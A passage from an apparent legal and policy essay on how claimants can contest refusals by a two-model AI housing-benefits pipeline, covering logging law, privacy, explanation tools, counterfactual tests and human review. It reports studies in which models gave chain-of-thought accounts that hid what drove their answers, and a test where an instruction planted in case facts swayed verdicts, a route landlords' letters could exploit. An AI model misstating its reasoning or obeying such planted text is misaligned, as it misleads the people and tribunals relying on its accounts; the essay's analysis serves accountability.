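If the average in step 2 is 0.69, the claimant's own vector added only 0.02, and the claimant would have been refused with almost anyone's documents. The claimant should then look for errors in the form entries, or challenge the pipeline for giving the documents so little weight. If the average is 0.45, something in the claimant's documents added 0.26. The expert can then edit the file one fact at a time, rerun model A, and check whether the house moves caused the increase.

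The expert should choose the 500 with care. If the form for a family of six is combined with the vector of a student living alone, model B's score may be meaningless because its training included no such case. Zhang and Emu prefer genuine messages from other examples to random noise partly for this reason, and the expert could go further by matching claimants on household size and income. Zhang and Emu's figures measure accuracy over many questions, so they don't show whether a message settled one answer. To challenge the whole pipeline, the expert could follow their design more closely by running a thousand past claims with the right vectors and then with swapped ones, and comparing how often each set of results agrees with the caseworkers' decisions.

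Like the urine samples that the controllers in *Banks* wanted retested, the stored vector lets the other side check a result, and it may also help to reveal the cause, but it is not a reason for the decision. If testing shows that four house moves raised the score, the office still has to say which rule of the scheme lets it refuse someone for moving. Having another model put the vector into words would not supply that rule.

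### What the law already requires organizations to keep

No general logging law clearly obliges anyone to keep a latent handoff. The EU's AI Act comes close in its aims. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to automatically record events throughout their lifetime that are relevant to identifying risks, monitoring the system after it goes on sale, and monitoring its operation. The Act lists the minimum that logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, including the input that led to a match and the people who checked the match. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act doesn't specify which data other systems should record.

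A regulator could argue that without the vector, nobody can trace how the housing pipeline functions. The vendor could answer that it logs the relevant events, which are the time, file number, score and outcome, and that a vector is not an event. *Recital 71*, which explains the purpose of the records, slightly supports the vendor because it mentions assessing compliance and monitoring products but not helping an affected person challenge a decision. The European Commission has to issue guidelines on applying Article 12, and those would be a natural place to settle the question.

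Article 19 requires the provider of a system to keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the organization that uses it. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the duty on users applies only "to the extent such logs are under their control", and the duty on providers has a similar limit. If a hosted model B deletes each vector after scoring it, neither the housing office nor the vendor may ever have had a log to keep. Six months is also short compared with litigation such as *Mobley v. Workday*, which began in 2023.

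None of these logging duties applies yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, they start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as benefits, credit and recruitment, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use on the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such a change. A housing office that bought the pipeline this year could therefore go nearly four years without any duty to log, and a recruiter using an identical one could go on indefinitely if its design stayed the same.

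The same regulation lets the EU's AI Office order a company to retain whatever data the office needs to assess compliance, which could preserve handoffs. This power covers a limited group of systems, mainly those whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model. A claimant can only complain and hope that the office acts.

In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender to keep a credit application for 25 months after notifying a consumer of its decision, or usually 12 months for business credit. The CFPB's text of the rule also covers "any other written or recorded information used in evaluating the application". That seems to include a vector that the software saved to disk, but not one that existed only in memory, because it was never recorded.

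However, the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.12*, lets a lender keep only the items entered from a written application if its computer decides solely on those items. That made sense for a points table, since anyone with the entries and the table could recompute the result. It makes less sense for a pipeline, because the comment doesn't require the lender to keep the models. The commentary does require lenders that send prescreened credit offers to keep the criteria they used to choose the recipients.

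California's employment rules come closest to covering a handoff. Since October 2025, the state's civil rights regulations have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. That data includes a system's inputs and outputs when the employer uses it. A vector passed from model A to model B is an output of one and an input to the other, so an applicant has a strong argument that it counts. But the duty applies to records that an employer creates or receives, so if the vendor sends only a score and discards the vector, the employer can say that it never had the vector.

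### The objection from privacy

Keeping more data about people exposes them to more harm. The GDPR requires organizations to collect only the personal data they need and keep it only as long as necessary, and Nian and colleagues concede that full audit records can conflict with these principles. A vector that raises a score because of a person's sex or health contains some trace of that information, so vectors are not anonymous. A thief who obtained the office's vectors and a copy of model A might recover some facts about the people concerned.

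For a single claim, though, keeping the vector adds little risk. The office already holds the payslips, tenancy agreement and letters, which reveal far more and take no technical skill to read. The vector comes from those documents, so the office can protect it under the same rules and delete it at the same time. A sensible retention period would run until the deadline for a challenge has passed and any challenge has ended, and the claimant could ask for longer. The GDPR's right to erasure exempts data needed for legal claims. After deletion, the commitment in the refusal letter is a 32-byte string that reveals nothing, provided the office has also deleted the random string.

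Removing names and addresses from the stored file prevents an exact rerun. Model A's vector depends on every token in its input, so the redacted file would produce a different vector and perhaps a different score. Encrypting the full file and giving the key to a separate custodian, such as the tribunal, protects the claimant better and keeps the file usable.

The swap test raises a harder problem because it uses other claimants' vectors, including those of people who were content with their decisions. The expert needs only the vectors, without names, and can run the test on the office's machines and take away only the scores. The office could also keep only a random sample of successful claims. A strict limit on what the vectors may be used for is more important than either measure, because the archive is valuable for training the next model and the vendor could also use it to score the same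 people for a landlord or an employer.

Tests for discrimination need still more sensitive information, such as each claimant's ethnic group. The AI Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process such data to detect and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus extends this permission to organizations that use those systems, and its preamble gives bias in risk-scoring tools for public permits as an example of harm. The permission is exceptional, applies only where strictly necessary, and comes with safeguards. It covers testing, so the office couldn't rely on it to add claimants' ethnic origin to the file that model A reads.

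## Reasons written after the decision by another model

A replay can show an expert what the pipeline did, but it doesn't produce a sentence that the housing office could put in a letter. To generate a reason, the office could give the file to a separate language model and ask it to justify the refusal, or use a tool that translates the stored vector into English. If a model in the pipeline wrote out its reasoning before answering, the office could quote that text instead. That text dates from the time of the decision, but it can be just as unfaithful as a reason written later.

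### Asking a language model to justify the outcome

The simplest method is to paste the claimant's file into a chatbot, add that the office refused the claim, and ask why. The chatbot has no access to the vector or to model B, so it can only look for facts that usually count against a claimant. If a payslip is missing, it will probably mention that, whether or not the missing payslip affected the score.

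People also sometimes give reasons for choices they did not make. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a 2005 experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces. On some trials the researchers secretly swapped the chosen face for the rejected one, and many participants explained why they had preferred the face they had rejected. The researchers knew these explanations were wrong only because they had recorded the original choice.

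A model that has the decision rules can do better, but its explanation may still mislead. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gave 20 language models refused requests along with the exact rules behind each refusal, including American rules on food aid, public housing and student aid. In one public housing case, a family had assets above the $100,000 limit and owned a home it could live in. Either fact barred admission. Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, explained only that the assets exceeded the limit. The explanation was true and cited the right regulation, but a family that reduced its assets and reapplied would be refused again because of the home.

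Arunkumar used the rules to calculate whether changing the facts cited in an explanation could reverse the refusal. Of 17,859 explanations that gave at least one complete, correct reason, 37% failed this check. For refusals with several reasons, the strongest commercial models passed it 92% to 99% of the time, and the lowest-scoring model passed it 23% of the time. Asking a second model whether the stated reasons were correct did not help, because it approved nearly all of them.

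The models in this experiment had exact rules to read. A chatbot explaining the housing refusal would have none, so it could only guess.

### Reading a chain of thought

A chain of thought looks like better evidence because the model writes it before giving its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for calling a chain of thought faithful: the steps must be relevant to the answer, the answer must depend on them, the text must include every important cause, and the reasoning must be sound.

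Barez and colleagues review many experiments in which models failed these conditions. In one, researchers added a hint to the question that suggested an answer. The models usually adopted that answer, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a memorized table of sums, but when asked how it got the answer, it described carrying digits, as taught in school. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning that experiments with hints can overstate the problem.

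Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested legal reasoning. They gave a model the facts of a case and asked, for example, whether those facts showed a violation of Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Then they asked the same question about Article 3, which prohibits torture. The model had to name the authority it relied on. If the verdict depended on the named article, it should often change when the article does.

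They ran seven open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on about thirty cases per comparison. When required to name the governing authority, the models named the correct one in 66.7% to 100% of their answers, but swapping the authority changed the verdict much less often:

| Task | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| European human rights cases and classifying U.S. Supreme Court cases by subject | 30.0% to 76.7% |
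| Deciding whether a contract contains a given obligation | 43.3% to 50.0% |
| Choosing what a cited precedent decided | 0.0% to 21.7% |

Some unchanged verdicts were probably correct, since the same facts may violate both articles or neither. In the task about precedents, the researchers replaced the case's name with "Doe v. Roe" but left the surrounding text, which might still let a careful reader choose the right answer. Some changes, however, were noise. On one pair of human rights articles, rewording the question without altering its meaning changed 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts, while swapping the article changed 31.0% to 58.6%. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but a correct citation is still weak evidence that the cited rule decided the case.

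Sadhu and colleagues also added a fake "registry note" to the facts, with an instruction to find a violation. The models complied 73.3% to 96.4% of the time. A benefit file contains letters from landlords and employers, any of whom could insert a similar instruction. The written reasons might still cite the correct rule of the scheme.

In the housing pipeline, a chain of thought from model A would in any case say nothing about how model B scored the vector.

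### Asking an activation oracle

An activation oracle is a language model that researchers have trained to answer questions about another model's internal numbers. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one by further training a copy of the model whose numbers it will read. To question an oracle about the housing vector, an expert would proceed as follows:

1. Take the vector v that model A produced for the claim.
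2. Write a prompt that contains a placeholder token and a question, such as "What stands out about this person's history?"
3. Let the oracle process the prompt through its second layer. Then rescale v to the length of the placeholder's own vector h and add the two: h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖, where the double bars mean length.
4. Let the oracle process the remaining layers and write an answer.

The rescaling preserves the direction of v but discards its length. If model B also responds to the length, the oracle can't detect that.

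Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about the instructions a model had received, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text. The rest were requests for the words just before or after the point the vectors came from. The researchers then tested the oracles on facts that the text did not state. One test used models that had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it.

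| Hidden fact | Model that held it | Oracle's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A secret word | Gemma-2-9B | 21% |
| A detail about an invented person | Three open models, 8 to 70 billion parameters | about 14% |
| The same kind of detail | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 35% |
| A concealed instruction | Llama-3.3-70B | 59% |

The best earlier method for interpreting internal numbers found only 4% of the secret words, so 21% was a clear advance. An address history should be easier to read, because it is written in the file.

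The oracles also answer when they are unsure, because their training didn't teach them to express doubt. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles for open models of 8 to 27 billion parameters on the secret words, and they were right 17% to 65% of the time. Asking an oracle to rate its own confidence was useless. One reported 100% confidence in both a right and a wrong answer. Asking the same question twenty times and counting how often the most common answer came up was more informative, and gave 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

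*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) used such agreement as a filter. Accepting an answer only if at least eight of ten attempts agreed raised accuracy on the secret words from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the items passed. If the housing vectors behaved the same way, the office would get no reason for about four claims in five.

An oracle can also be right without revealing anything new. It may reconstruct the text near the vector and answer from that, a problem researchers call text inversion. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, on some tasks, descriptions of internal numbers seemed to add nothing to what a model could learn from the original text. "Irregular address history" might therefore be only a summary of the file, which a caseworker could have written without the vector.

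Other studies report practical problems. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a judge model rated 49.4% of an oracle's answers as vague or generic. A conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, adds that the oracles confidently invent details when pressed to be specific. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that further training an oracle on the model it reads can leave it unable to report the concept it should find. Accuracy can also depend on which layer the vectors come from. For one model, Torrielli and colleagues got 6% of answers right with vectors from halfway through the layers and 41% with vectors from three quarters of the way through. The housing office can't choose the layer, because only one vector reached model B.

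### Describing a vector and rebuilding it

A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations without needing a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a team at the AI company Anthropic trains two copies of the model under study as a pair. The verbalizer receives a vector in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it. The reconstructor reads only that description and tries to reproduce the original vector.

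Training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt vector is close to the original. Nobody has to know the correct description, because the comparison is between two lists of numbers. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt vectors) ÷ (average squared error from always guessing the mean vector)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 1.00 and the rebuilt vectors have an error of 0.30, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.70. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models, including the large Opus 4.6.

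These scores don't measure whether the description is true. The researchers found that the verbalizers made false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat throughout training. Claims about broad themes were more reliable than claims about details. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64% of the claims about themes were plausible for Opus 4.6, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details. A description of the housing vector might therefore be right about unstable housing but wrong about the number of moves.

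The same post reports an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old open model. Before its main training, a verbalizer normally learns to imitate another model's summaries of texts. The experimenters replaced these summaries with deliberately false ones. The resulting autoencoder reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for the normal version, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Even in the normal version, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during training. Larger models such as Opus do better, but an office can't cite a high FVE as evidence that a description is accurate.

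Šekrst and Geld explain that a description can identify a vector well enough for the reconstructor to rebuild it and still be wrong about what the vector does. They compare this to a witness who describes a suspect well enough for a police lineup but may be mistaken about what the suspect did. In "irregular address history, which raised the risk", the first three words may be enough to identify the vector, and the training does not check whether the address history raised the risk.

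The reconstructor does allow one such check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that when Claude was about to write a rhyme, the verbalizer's description of its internal state mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", adjusted related words to match, rebuilt vectors from both descriptions, and added the difference to the model's own vector. The model changed its rhyme in about half the attempts. An expert could similarly change "irregular address history" to "stable address history", add the difference to the stored vector and run model B. If the score fell from 0.71 to below the threshold, the address history probably mattered. If the score didn't fall, the expert would learn little, because the method often fails.

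A vendor could train such a tool, but it would be expensive. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, the main training stage took a day and a half on two servers with eight graphics chips each. The vendor would have to train the tool on the layer that supplies the handoff, and probably retrain it whenever it replaced model A.

### Two tests for any stated reason

An expert who can rerun the pipeline can test a reason, whichever method produced it. In the change test, the expert alters only the fact that the reason names and checks whether the outcome changes. In the isolation test, the expert keeps that fact, replaces everything else and checks whether the outcome stays the same. Sadhu and colleagues applied a change test to a rule by swapping the legal authority.

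Suppose that the expert runs both tests on the house moves:

| File given to model A | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| As submitted, with four moves | 0.71 | Refused |
| One move, everything else as submitted | 0.58 | Accepted |
| Four moves, everything else from typical successful claims | 0.67 | Refused |

The moves pass both tests, so they were enough to cause the refusal and the refusal depended on them. If the last score had been 0.52, the moves would have caused the refusal only in combination with something else in the file, and "irregular address history" would be a true but incomplete reason.

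A faithful reason can also fail the change test. Suppose the claimant had both the four moves and an eight-month gap in employment, and either alone was enough to push the score over 0.65. Correcting only one would leave the claim refused, as with the family that had both too many assets and a home. If changing one fact doesn't change the decision, an expert should try changing facts in pairs before calling the reason false.

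As with swapped vectors, the replacements in the isolation test should come from many real claims. If the expert deletes the payslips and letters instead, the score may reflect how unusual the file is for model A.

An expert can also apply the change test inside a model, by removing a feature and checking whether the output changes. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) did this with GPT-2 small, a very small model from 2019, on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Munigety found internal features that responded strongly to particular names. Removing one of them weakened the model's preference for the right name, but with fifteen removed at once the model was still correct on 98% of prompts. The more selective features also tended to have less effect on the answer. If larger models behave similarly, a tool might find a clear trace of the address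 history in the vector even though that history hardly affected the score.

### What a tribunal should require

If the office's tool reads the stored vector and outputs "irregular address history", that phrase is at most evidence of what caused the refusal. It is not the ground for the refusal, because nobody based the refusal on it. Under *Chenery*, the office could rely on the address history only by making a new decision.

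The phrase can still be evidence of what caused the decision. A claimant can use it to argue that an improper factor decided the claim, and a European office might offer it when someone asks how the system actually used their data.

Šekrst and Geld propose three conditions for treating such descriptions as evidence. Someone must check the description by a method that could prove it wrong, the report must separate what identifies the vector from claims about its effect, and the standard of proof must rise with the cost of a mistake. They were writing about audits of AI systems, but the conditions suit a tribunal too. Before relying on the phrase, it should require the office to show the following:

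1. The tool read this claimant's vector, which the office can show with the commitment printed in the refusal letter, and the tool's training matches the version of model A that produced the vector.
2. The phrase refers to a definite fact. "Irregular" could describe four moves, a month between tenancies, or an address that the scanning software misread.
3. The tool gives the same answer on repeated runs and when the expert rewords the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording shifted the scores of their own question-answering tools by about 10%.
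4. The fact affected the score, which requires the change test. The isolation test shows whether other facts were needed as well.

The claimant's expert should be able to repeat all of this, including the runs whose output the office chose not to present.

### Relying on a stated error rate

If an office can't run the change test, for instance because the vendor has deleted the old model A, it could offer the tool's output and error rate. Tribunals routinely accept fallible evidence. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), judges in American federal trials consider whether anyone has tested an expert's method and how often it goes wrong. Housing hearings are usually less formal, but the same questions make sense there. An office can also test a tool on a thousand past claims, which it can't do with an official's account of their own motives.

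The claimant also benefits, because a phrase with a known chance of being wrong is more useful than "criteria not met" if it prompts them to send the landlord's letter. Even an unreliable description can lead to a discovery. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the verbalizer's descriptions repeatedly suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to training data in which the questions had been translated into English but the answers had not.

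As with the vendor's 95% agreement figure, however, high overall accuracy can hide a high error rate among the cases that matter. Suppose testers study 1,000 past refusals, made while the old model A still worked, and find that 100 of them depended on the address history. The tool names the address history in 70 of those cases and in 90 of the other 900. It is right about this factor in 880 cases, or 88%. But of the 160 cases where it names the address history, it is right in only 70, or 44%. The 44% is the relevant figure for a tribunal reviewing a refusal that the tool has attributed to the address history.

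The main objection is that nobody has measured such a rate for decisions like these. The published figures come mostly from small open models and from tests in which researchers had planted the answer. Torrielli and colleagues got the best results by having the oracle choose among 20 listed words, one of which was always right. A housing office can't list every possible cause of a refusal, and if the real cause is missing, the oracle will still choose a listed one.

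The office also controls the evidence, because it chooses the tool, the question and the number of attempts, and it has an interest in giving a reason that sounds respectable. If ten runs give "irregular address history" six times and "incomplete income evidence" four times, the office may prefer to report the second reason. Further training can make this worse by unintentionally creating blind spots for particular concepts.

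These objections are stronger if nobody can rerun the pipeline any more, because the error rate is then the only indication of whether the phrase is true. If someone can rerun it, the change test provides the proof and the tool only suggests what to test. Its suggestions are useful because an expert might never think of counting house moves, and a wrong one can be ruled out with one more run.

In that case, the tribunal should not let the office defend the refusal with an output that nobody can check, because the office chose the pipeline and could have kept model A. The claimant had no control over either choice and should be able to use the same output to obtain a fresh decision. At 44%, the output would justify ordering the office to look at the claim again, but not a finding that the house moves caused the refusal.

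## Challenging the outcome without knowing the reason

A claimant who can't find out why the pipeline refused a claim can still try to show that the refusal was wrong. This differs from seeking recourse, which means accepting the decision and asking what to change before applying again. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes recourse as looking forward and contesting as looking back. The office has little reason to refuse help to a person seeking recourse. A person contesting a decision assumes that the office made a mistake, and the office may not want to find it.

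Planning and appealing also call for different facts. A claimant may plan better if they know that someone with fewer house moves would have passed. Knowing that someone born in another country would have passed doesn't help them plan, but it is strong evidence for an appeal.

### Probing a pipeline from outside

Some tools test a model by changing its inputs and recording what happens to the output, without anyone needing to understand its internal numbers. They can produce a counterfactual explanation, which names a change to the facts that would have changed the outcome. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a lender that refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 and would have accepted one who earned £45,000. Software usually looks for the smallest change that reverses the result, but many different changes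 may do so, and Wachter and colleagues think a varied set is often more helpful than the smallest change.

In the housing case, the score was 0.71 with four house moves and 0.58 with one. If each move adds the same amount, about 0.043, the score would be 0.67 with three moves and 0.62 with two. The explanation would then be that the office would have accepted the claim if the claimant had moved only twice.

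LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, estimates how much each fact counted in one person's case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any classifier. The software makes many altered copies of the person's record, has the model score each one, and fits a weighted sum to the scores:

g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is a fact, such as the number of house moves, and each w is its weight. The software chooses the weights that minimize the average of (g(x) − p̂(x))², where p̂(x) is the model's own score. With the figures above, the weight for house moves would be about 0.04.

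Like the change test, both tools cover only the facts in the file that somebody thinks to vary.

### Why an error nearby is not enough

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that results like these do not justify overturning a decision. They compare the actual decision with two others the office might have made. In the housing case, let 1 mean refusal and 0 mean acceptance, and let y be 1 if the claimant does not meet the scheme's conditions.

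| Decision | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | d* = y | Refuse exactly those who don't qualify |
| Supported by the facts | d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ | Refuse if the true facts x make the probability of not qualifying higher than the threshold τ |
| Actual | d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ | Refuse if the model's estimate from the recorded facts x̃ is higher than τ |

A decision is normatively contestable if it is wrong about the person (d̂(x̃) ≠ d*). It is epistemically contestable if the true facts, properly weighed, do not support it (d̂(x̃) ≠ d(x)). A refusal can be wrong about the person and still be reasonable on the facts available, for instance if a claimant qualifies but looks ineligible on file. Both definitions use the office's own aim and threshold, without assessing whether those are acceptable.

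People usually combine a tool's result with an intuition, such as the idea that similar people should get the same decision. A simplified version of one of Freiesleben and colleagues' counterexamples shows why this can mislead. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose chance of repaying exceeds 50%. That chance equals a single fact x, between 0 and 1. The lender's model wrongly estimates it as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise.

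An applicant with x = 0.2 is given an estimated 40% chance of repaying and is refused a loan. A counterfactual search finds that an applicant with x = 0.26 would have got an estimate of 52% and a loan. The refused applicant can fairly object that two such similar people should get the same answer, but the refusal was correct. The lender's mistake was to approve the other applicant, whose real chance of repaying is only 26%.

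LIME can mislead in a similar way. For an applicant with x = 0.6, it would show that a higher x lowers the model's estimate, although a higher x actually makes repayment more likely. The model is clearly faulty here, since it estimates the applicant's chance of repaying at 80% when the true chance is 60%, but the lender still correctly approves the loan.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove a general result for these tools and for Anchors, which looks for facts that keep the decision the same while other facts vary. Even if the person's intuition is right, a conflict with the tool's result shows only that the model makes a mistake on some case similar to theirs, as most models do. A claimant who learns that two moves would have been acceptable therefore has good reason to ask questions, but has not shown that the office should have paid.

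### Evidence that justifies a reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should, by an office's own standards, persuade it to reverse a decision: a wrong input, relevant evidence that the model never saw, and disagreement among equally good models.

**A wrong input.** A decision is epistemically contestable if the recorded facts are false and the model decides differently on the true ones. This assumes that the model is right, which an office can hardly deny while relying on it. If the scanning software misread the claimant's rent, the tenancy agreement proves the error. But correcting it could change all 4,096 numbers, so only rerunning the pipeline on the corrected file would show the effect on the score. If nobody can rerun it, the office should have to decide the claim again, since it could have kept the models.

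Some wrong inputs would not show up in the file. If Model A treated a landlord's address in a letter as another of the claimant's homes, every document would still be accurate, and the mistake would exist only in the vector. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend that people learn what information the system used about them and be able to query the model with different inputs. Showing this claimant the file would not reveal the mistake, but a query that removed the landlord's address might.

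**Evidence the model never saw.** The landlord's letter about the sale of the building could be what Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence. New evidence e is overruling if adding it changes the decision that the facts support, so that d(x) ≠ d(x, e). They prove that an ideal predictor makes no more mistakes on average with extra evidence than without it. This supports a duty to consider the letter, but the vendor's models are not ideal predictors. If the office just adds the letter to the file and reruns the pipeline, the score might rise because model A associates such letters with unstable tenancies. A person has to judge what the letter means under the scheme. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* recommends letting people present relevant factors that the automated process left out, and not letting the system's criteria replace those in the law.

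Such evidence is also harder to find when no reason was given. A student accused of cheating, an example from Freiesleben and colleagues, knows to answer with drafts and a version history, but the housing claimant has no such accusation to answer.

A benefit claimant can sometimes prove that a refusal was wrong, because documents can settle whether the claimant meets the scheme's conditions. A loan applicant rarely can, because nobody can observe whether a rejected borrower would have repaid.

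Training a model involves some arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, so one process can produce many models that perform equally well overall but disagree about individuals. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, used the same method to build two models that predict admission to a selective American university, training one on a single year of applications and the other on two. The models were similarly accurate, but they put 73.2% of 19,545 applicants in different tenths of the score range.

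Freiesleben and colleagues use such disagreement to calculate a minimum error rate. An investigator trains many models by the same process and counts how many would refuse the person and how many would accept:

P(wrong) ≥ min(share refusing, share accepting)

If 70 of 100 versions of the pipeline refuse the housing claim and 30 accept it, either 30 or 70 of them must be wrong, so the error rate for this claimant is at least 30%. If they split evenly, the claimant had an equal chance of either result. The calculation assumes that the recorded facts are correct, and it gives the chance that a model from this process errs, not the chance that this refusal was wrong. Agreement among the models doesn't prove they are accurate, because 100 models trained on the same biased decisions can all make the same mistake.

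A claimant can use this evidence without knowing what raised the score, but will need the vendor to produce it. Retraining model B on stored vectors would probably take little compute, whereas retraining a language model such as model A would take much more. A vendor might therefore vary only model B and miss disagreement that could appear if it also varied model A. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge the cost of training several models, but question whether an organization that can't support challenges should automate the decision at all.

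Disagreement between models may not justify automatically paying the claimant, since two caseworkers might also disagree about the claim, and that would not normally be enough to win an appeal. But the office can measure the disagreement before it sends a refusal, and have a person decide the claims on which the models disagree.

### How much evidence should trigger a review

Freiesleben and colleagues ask what evidence should overturn a decision. Huang and Grote ask what should be enough to make the office reconsider it, a lower standard that a counterfactual explanation can meet. They define contestability narrowly, as giving a person information they can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked, and they consider only fully automated decisions about individuals.

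One of their examples is Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected after personality tests. If a better test result would have got him an interview, he has part of a case, but he would still have to show that his illness affected the result and was irrelevant to the work. A counterfactual explanation showing that an applicant would have got an interview if they had been white might be enough by itself.

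The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set discrimination aside and consider whether the model is accurate about the person. A counterfactual explanation can show that a forbidden factor changed the result, which is grounds for complaint even if the estimate was accurate. If the housing scheme doesn't let the office count house moves, proof that fewer moves would have reversed the refusal should at least trigger a review.

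Huang and Grote are less optimistic that people will get the explanation they need. An office that can choose among many true counterfactuals may give a harmless one, such as that a higher income would have changed the decision. Testing one trait at a time can also miss discrimination, because a model might treat an applicant no better for being white or for being a man, yet treat a white man better. Testing every combination of changes is laborious, since three yes-or-no traits take seven runs and ten take 1,023.

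Counterfactuals are also an inefficient way to find a wrong input. Huang and Grote imagine a bank that refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. She would discover this only if the explanation happened to mention the ratio, so the bank would do better to ask her to check her record.

They propose letting people put their own questions to the model, with a caseworker's help. An experienced caseworker might think to ask about house moves, which the claimant probably would not. The number of questions would have to be limited because the answers could leak private information or let someone copy the model. Stewart proposes a similar right to test systems with changed inputs, which licensed representatives would exercise where the stakes are high.

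### A fresh decision by a person

A caseworker could decide the claim again without the score, as in the fresh hearing considered under due process, and state a ground that the claimant could then dispute. Australian administrative law calls this merits review. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2019) explain in *Designing for Contestation* that a merits reviewer can make a new decision, whereas a court can only decide whether the process was lawful and order a new decision if it was not. People with a right to appeal can also request a statement of reasons, which should set out the findings on important facts, the evidence for them and the reasons for the decision. A caseworker could write one for the housing claim. Lyons and colleagues also ask whether an algorithmic review would give the same result. In the housing case it almost certainly would, because the same models would score the same file.

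*The right to human decision* distinguishes a right to have a person review an AI decision from a right to opt out of AI beforehand and a right to exclude machines from certain decisions entirely. Review after a refusal takes the office the least work, since it has to read only the refused files. But the reviewer must be able to reach a different decision. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls for an impartial reviewer with full access to the record, fixed deadlines and a duty to respond to substantial points.

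A fresh decision doesn't explain the first refusal. If the pipeline penalizes frequent movers, each successful appeal corrects only one claim, and frequent movers who don't appeal are still penalized.

### What reviewers do when they see the score

Reviewers may also defer to the pipeline's decision. A search found no figures from 2025 or 2026 on how often reviewers overturn automated refusals of benefits. Idaho's staff raised 62% of the care budgets they reconsidered, but that was a decade ago. The closest recent evidence comes from courts, universities and hospitals.

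*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, cites several studies in which people often overrode AI recommendations. It also describes a randomized trial in which providing recommendations had no effect. In one laboratory study, participants who saw algorithmic advice changed their predictions in only 7% of cases. But the evidence is weak overall, and many of the studies have a serious risk of bias.

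Lee and colleagues tested the effect of scores during a real admissions round by randomly choosing which of their two models' scores officers saw for each applicant. Among the 14,305 applicants whose scores differed, showing the higher one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33. The true effect could therefore be zero, or it could be about one point, which would matter because officers admitted only about 4% of these applicants. The officers clearly did not follow the scores mechanically. They read whole applications and had no threshold to apply, unlike a housing clerk who opens a claim that stage C has already refused.

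Experts can be easier to influence when they see a specific answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared pathologists' assessments before and after they saw an AI's answer. On average, they moved about halfway toward it, so an expert who would have said 40 and saw 60 would end up near 50. They moved toward the AI's answer whether or not it was better than their own, and the effect was stronger under time pressure.

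Seeing a number early also increases its influence. In an experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), participants made general estimates after reading background information and seeing a potentially misleading number. If the true answer was 100 and the number was 40, the average results correspond to an estimate of about 71 when the number came before the background and 81 when it came after. Showing a caseworker the score late would therefore reduce its influence but not remove it.

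*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that people rely less on an AI's recommendation if they have to decide before seeing it. The pathologists' results suggest that the office should go further and withhold the score until the reviewer's decision is final. The reviewer could still guess the result, because only refused claims reach an appeal. The office could prevent this by mixing some accepted claims into the reviewer's files.

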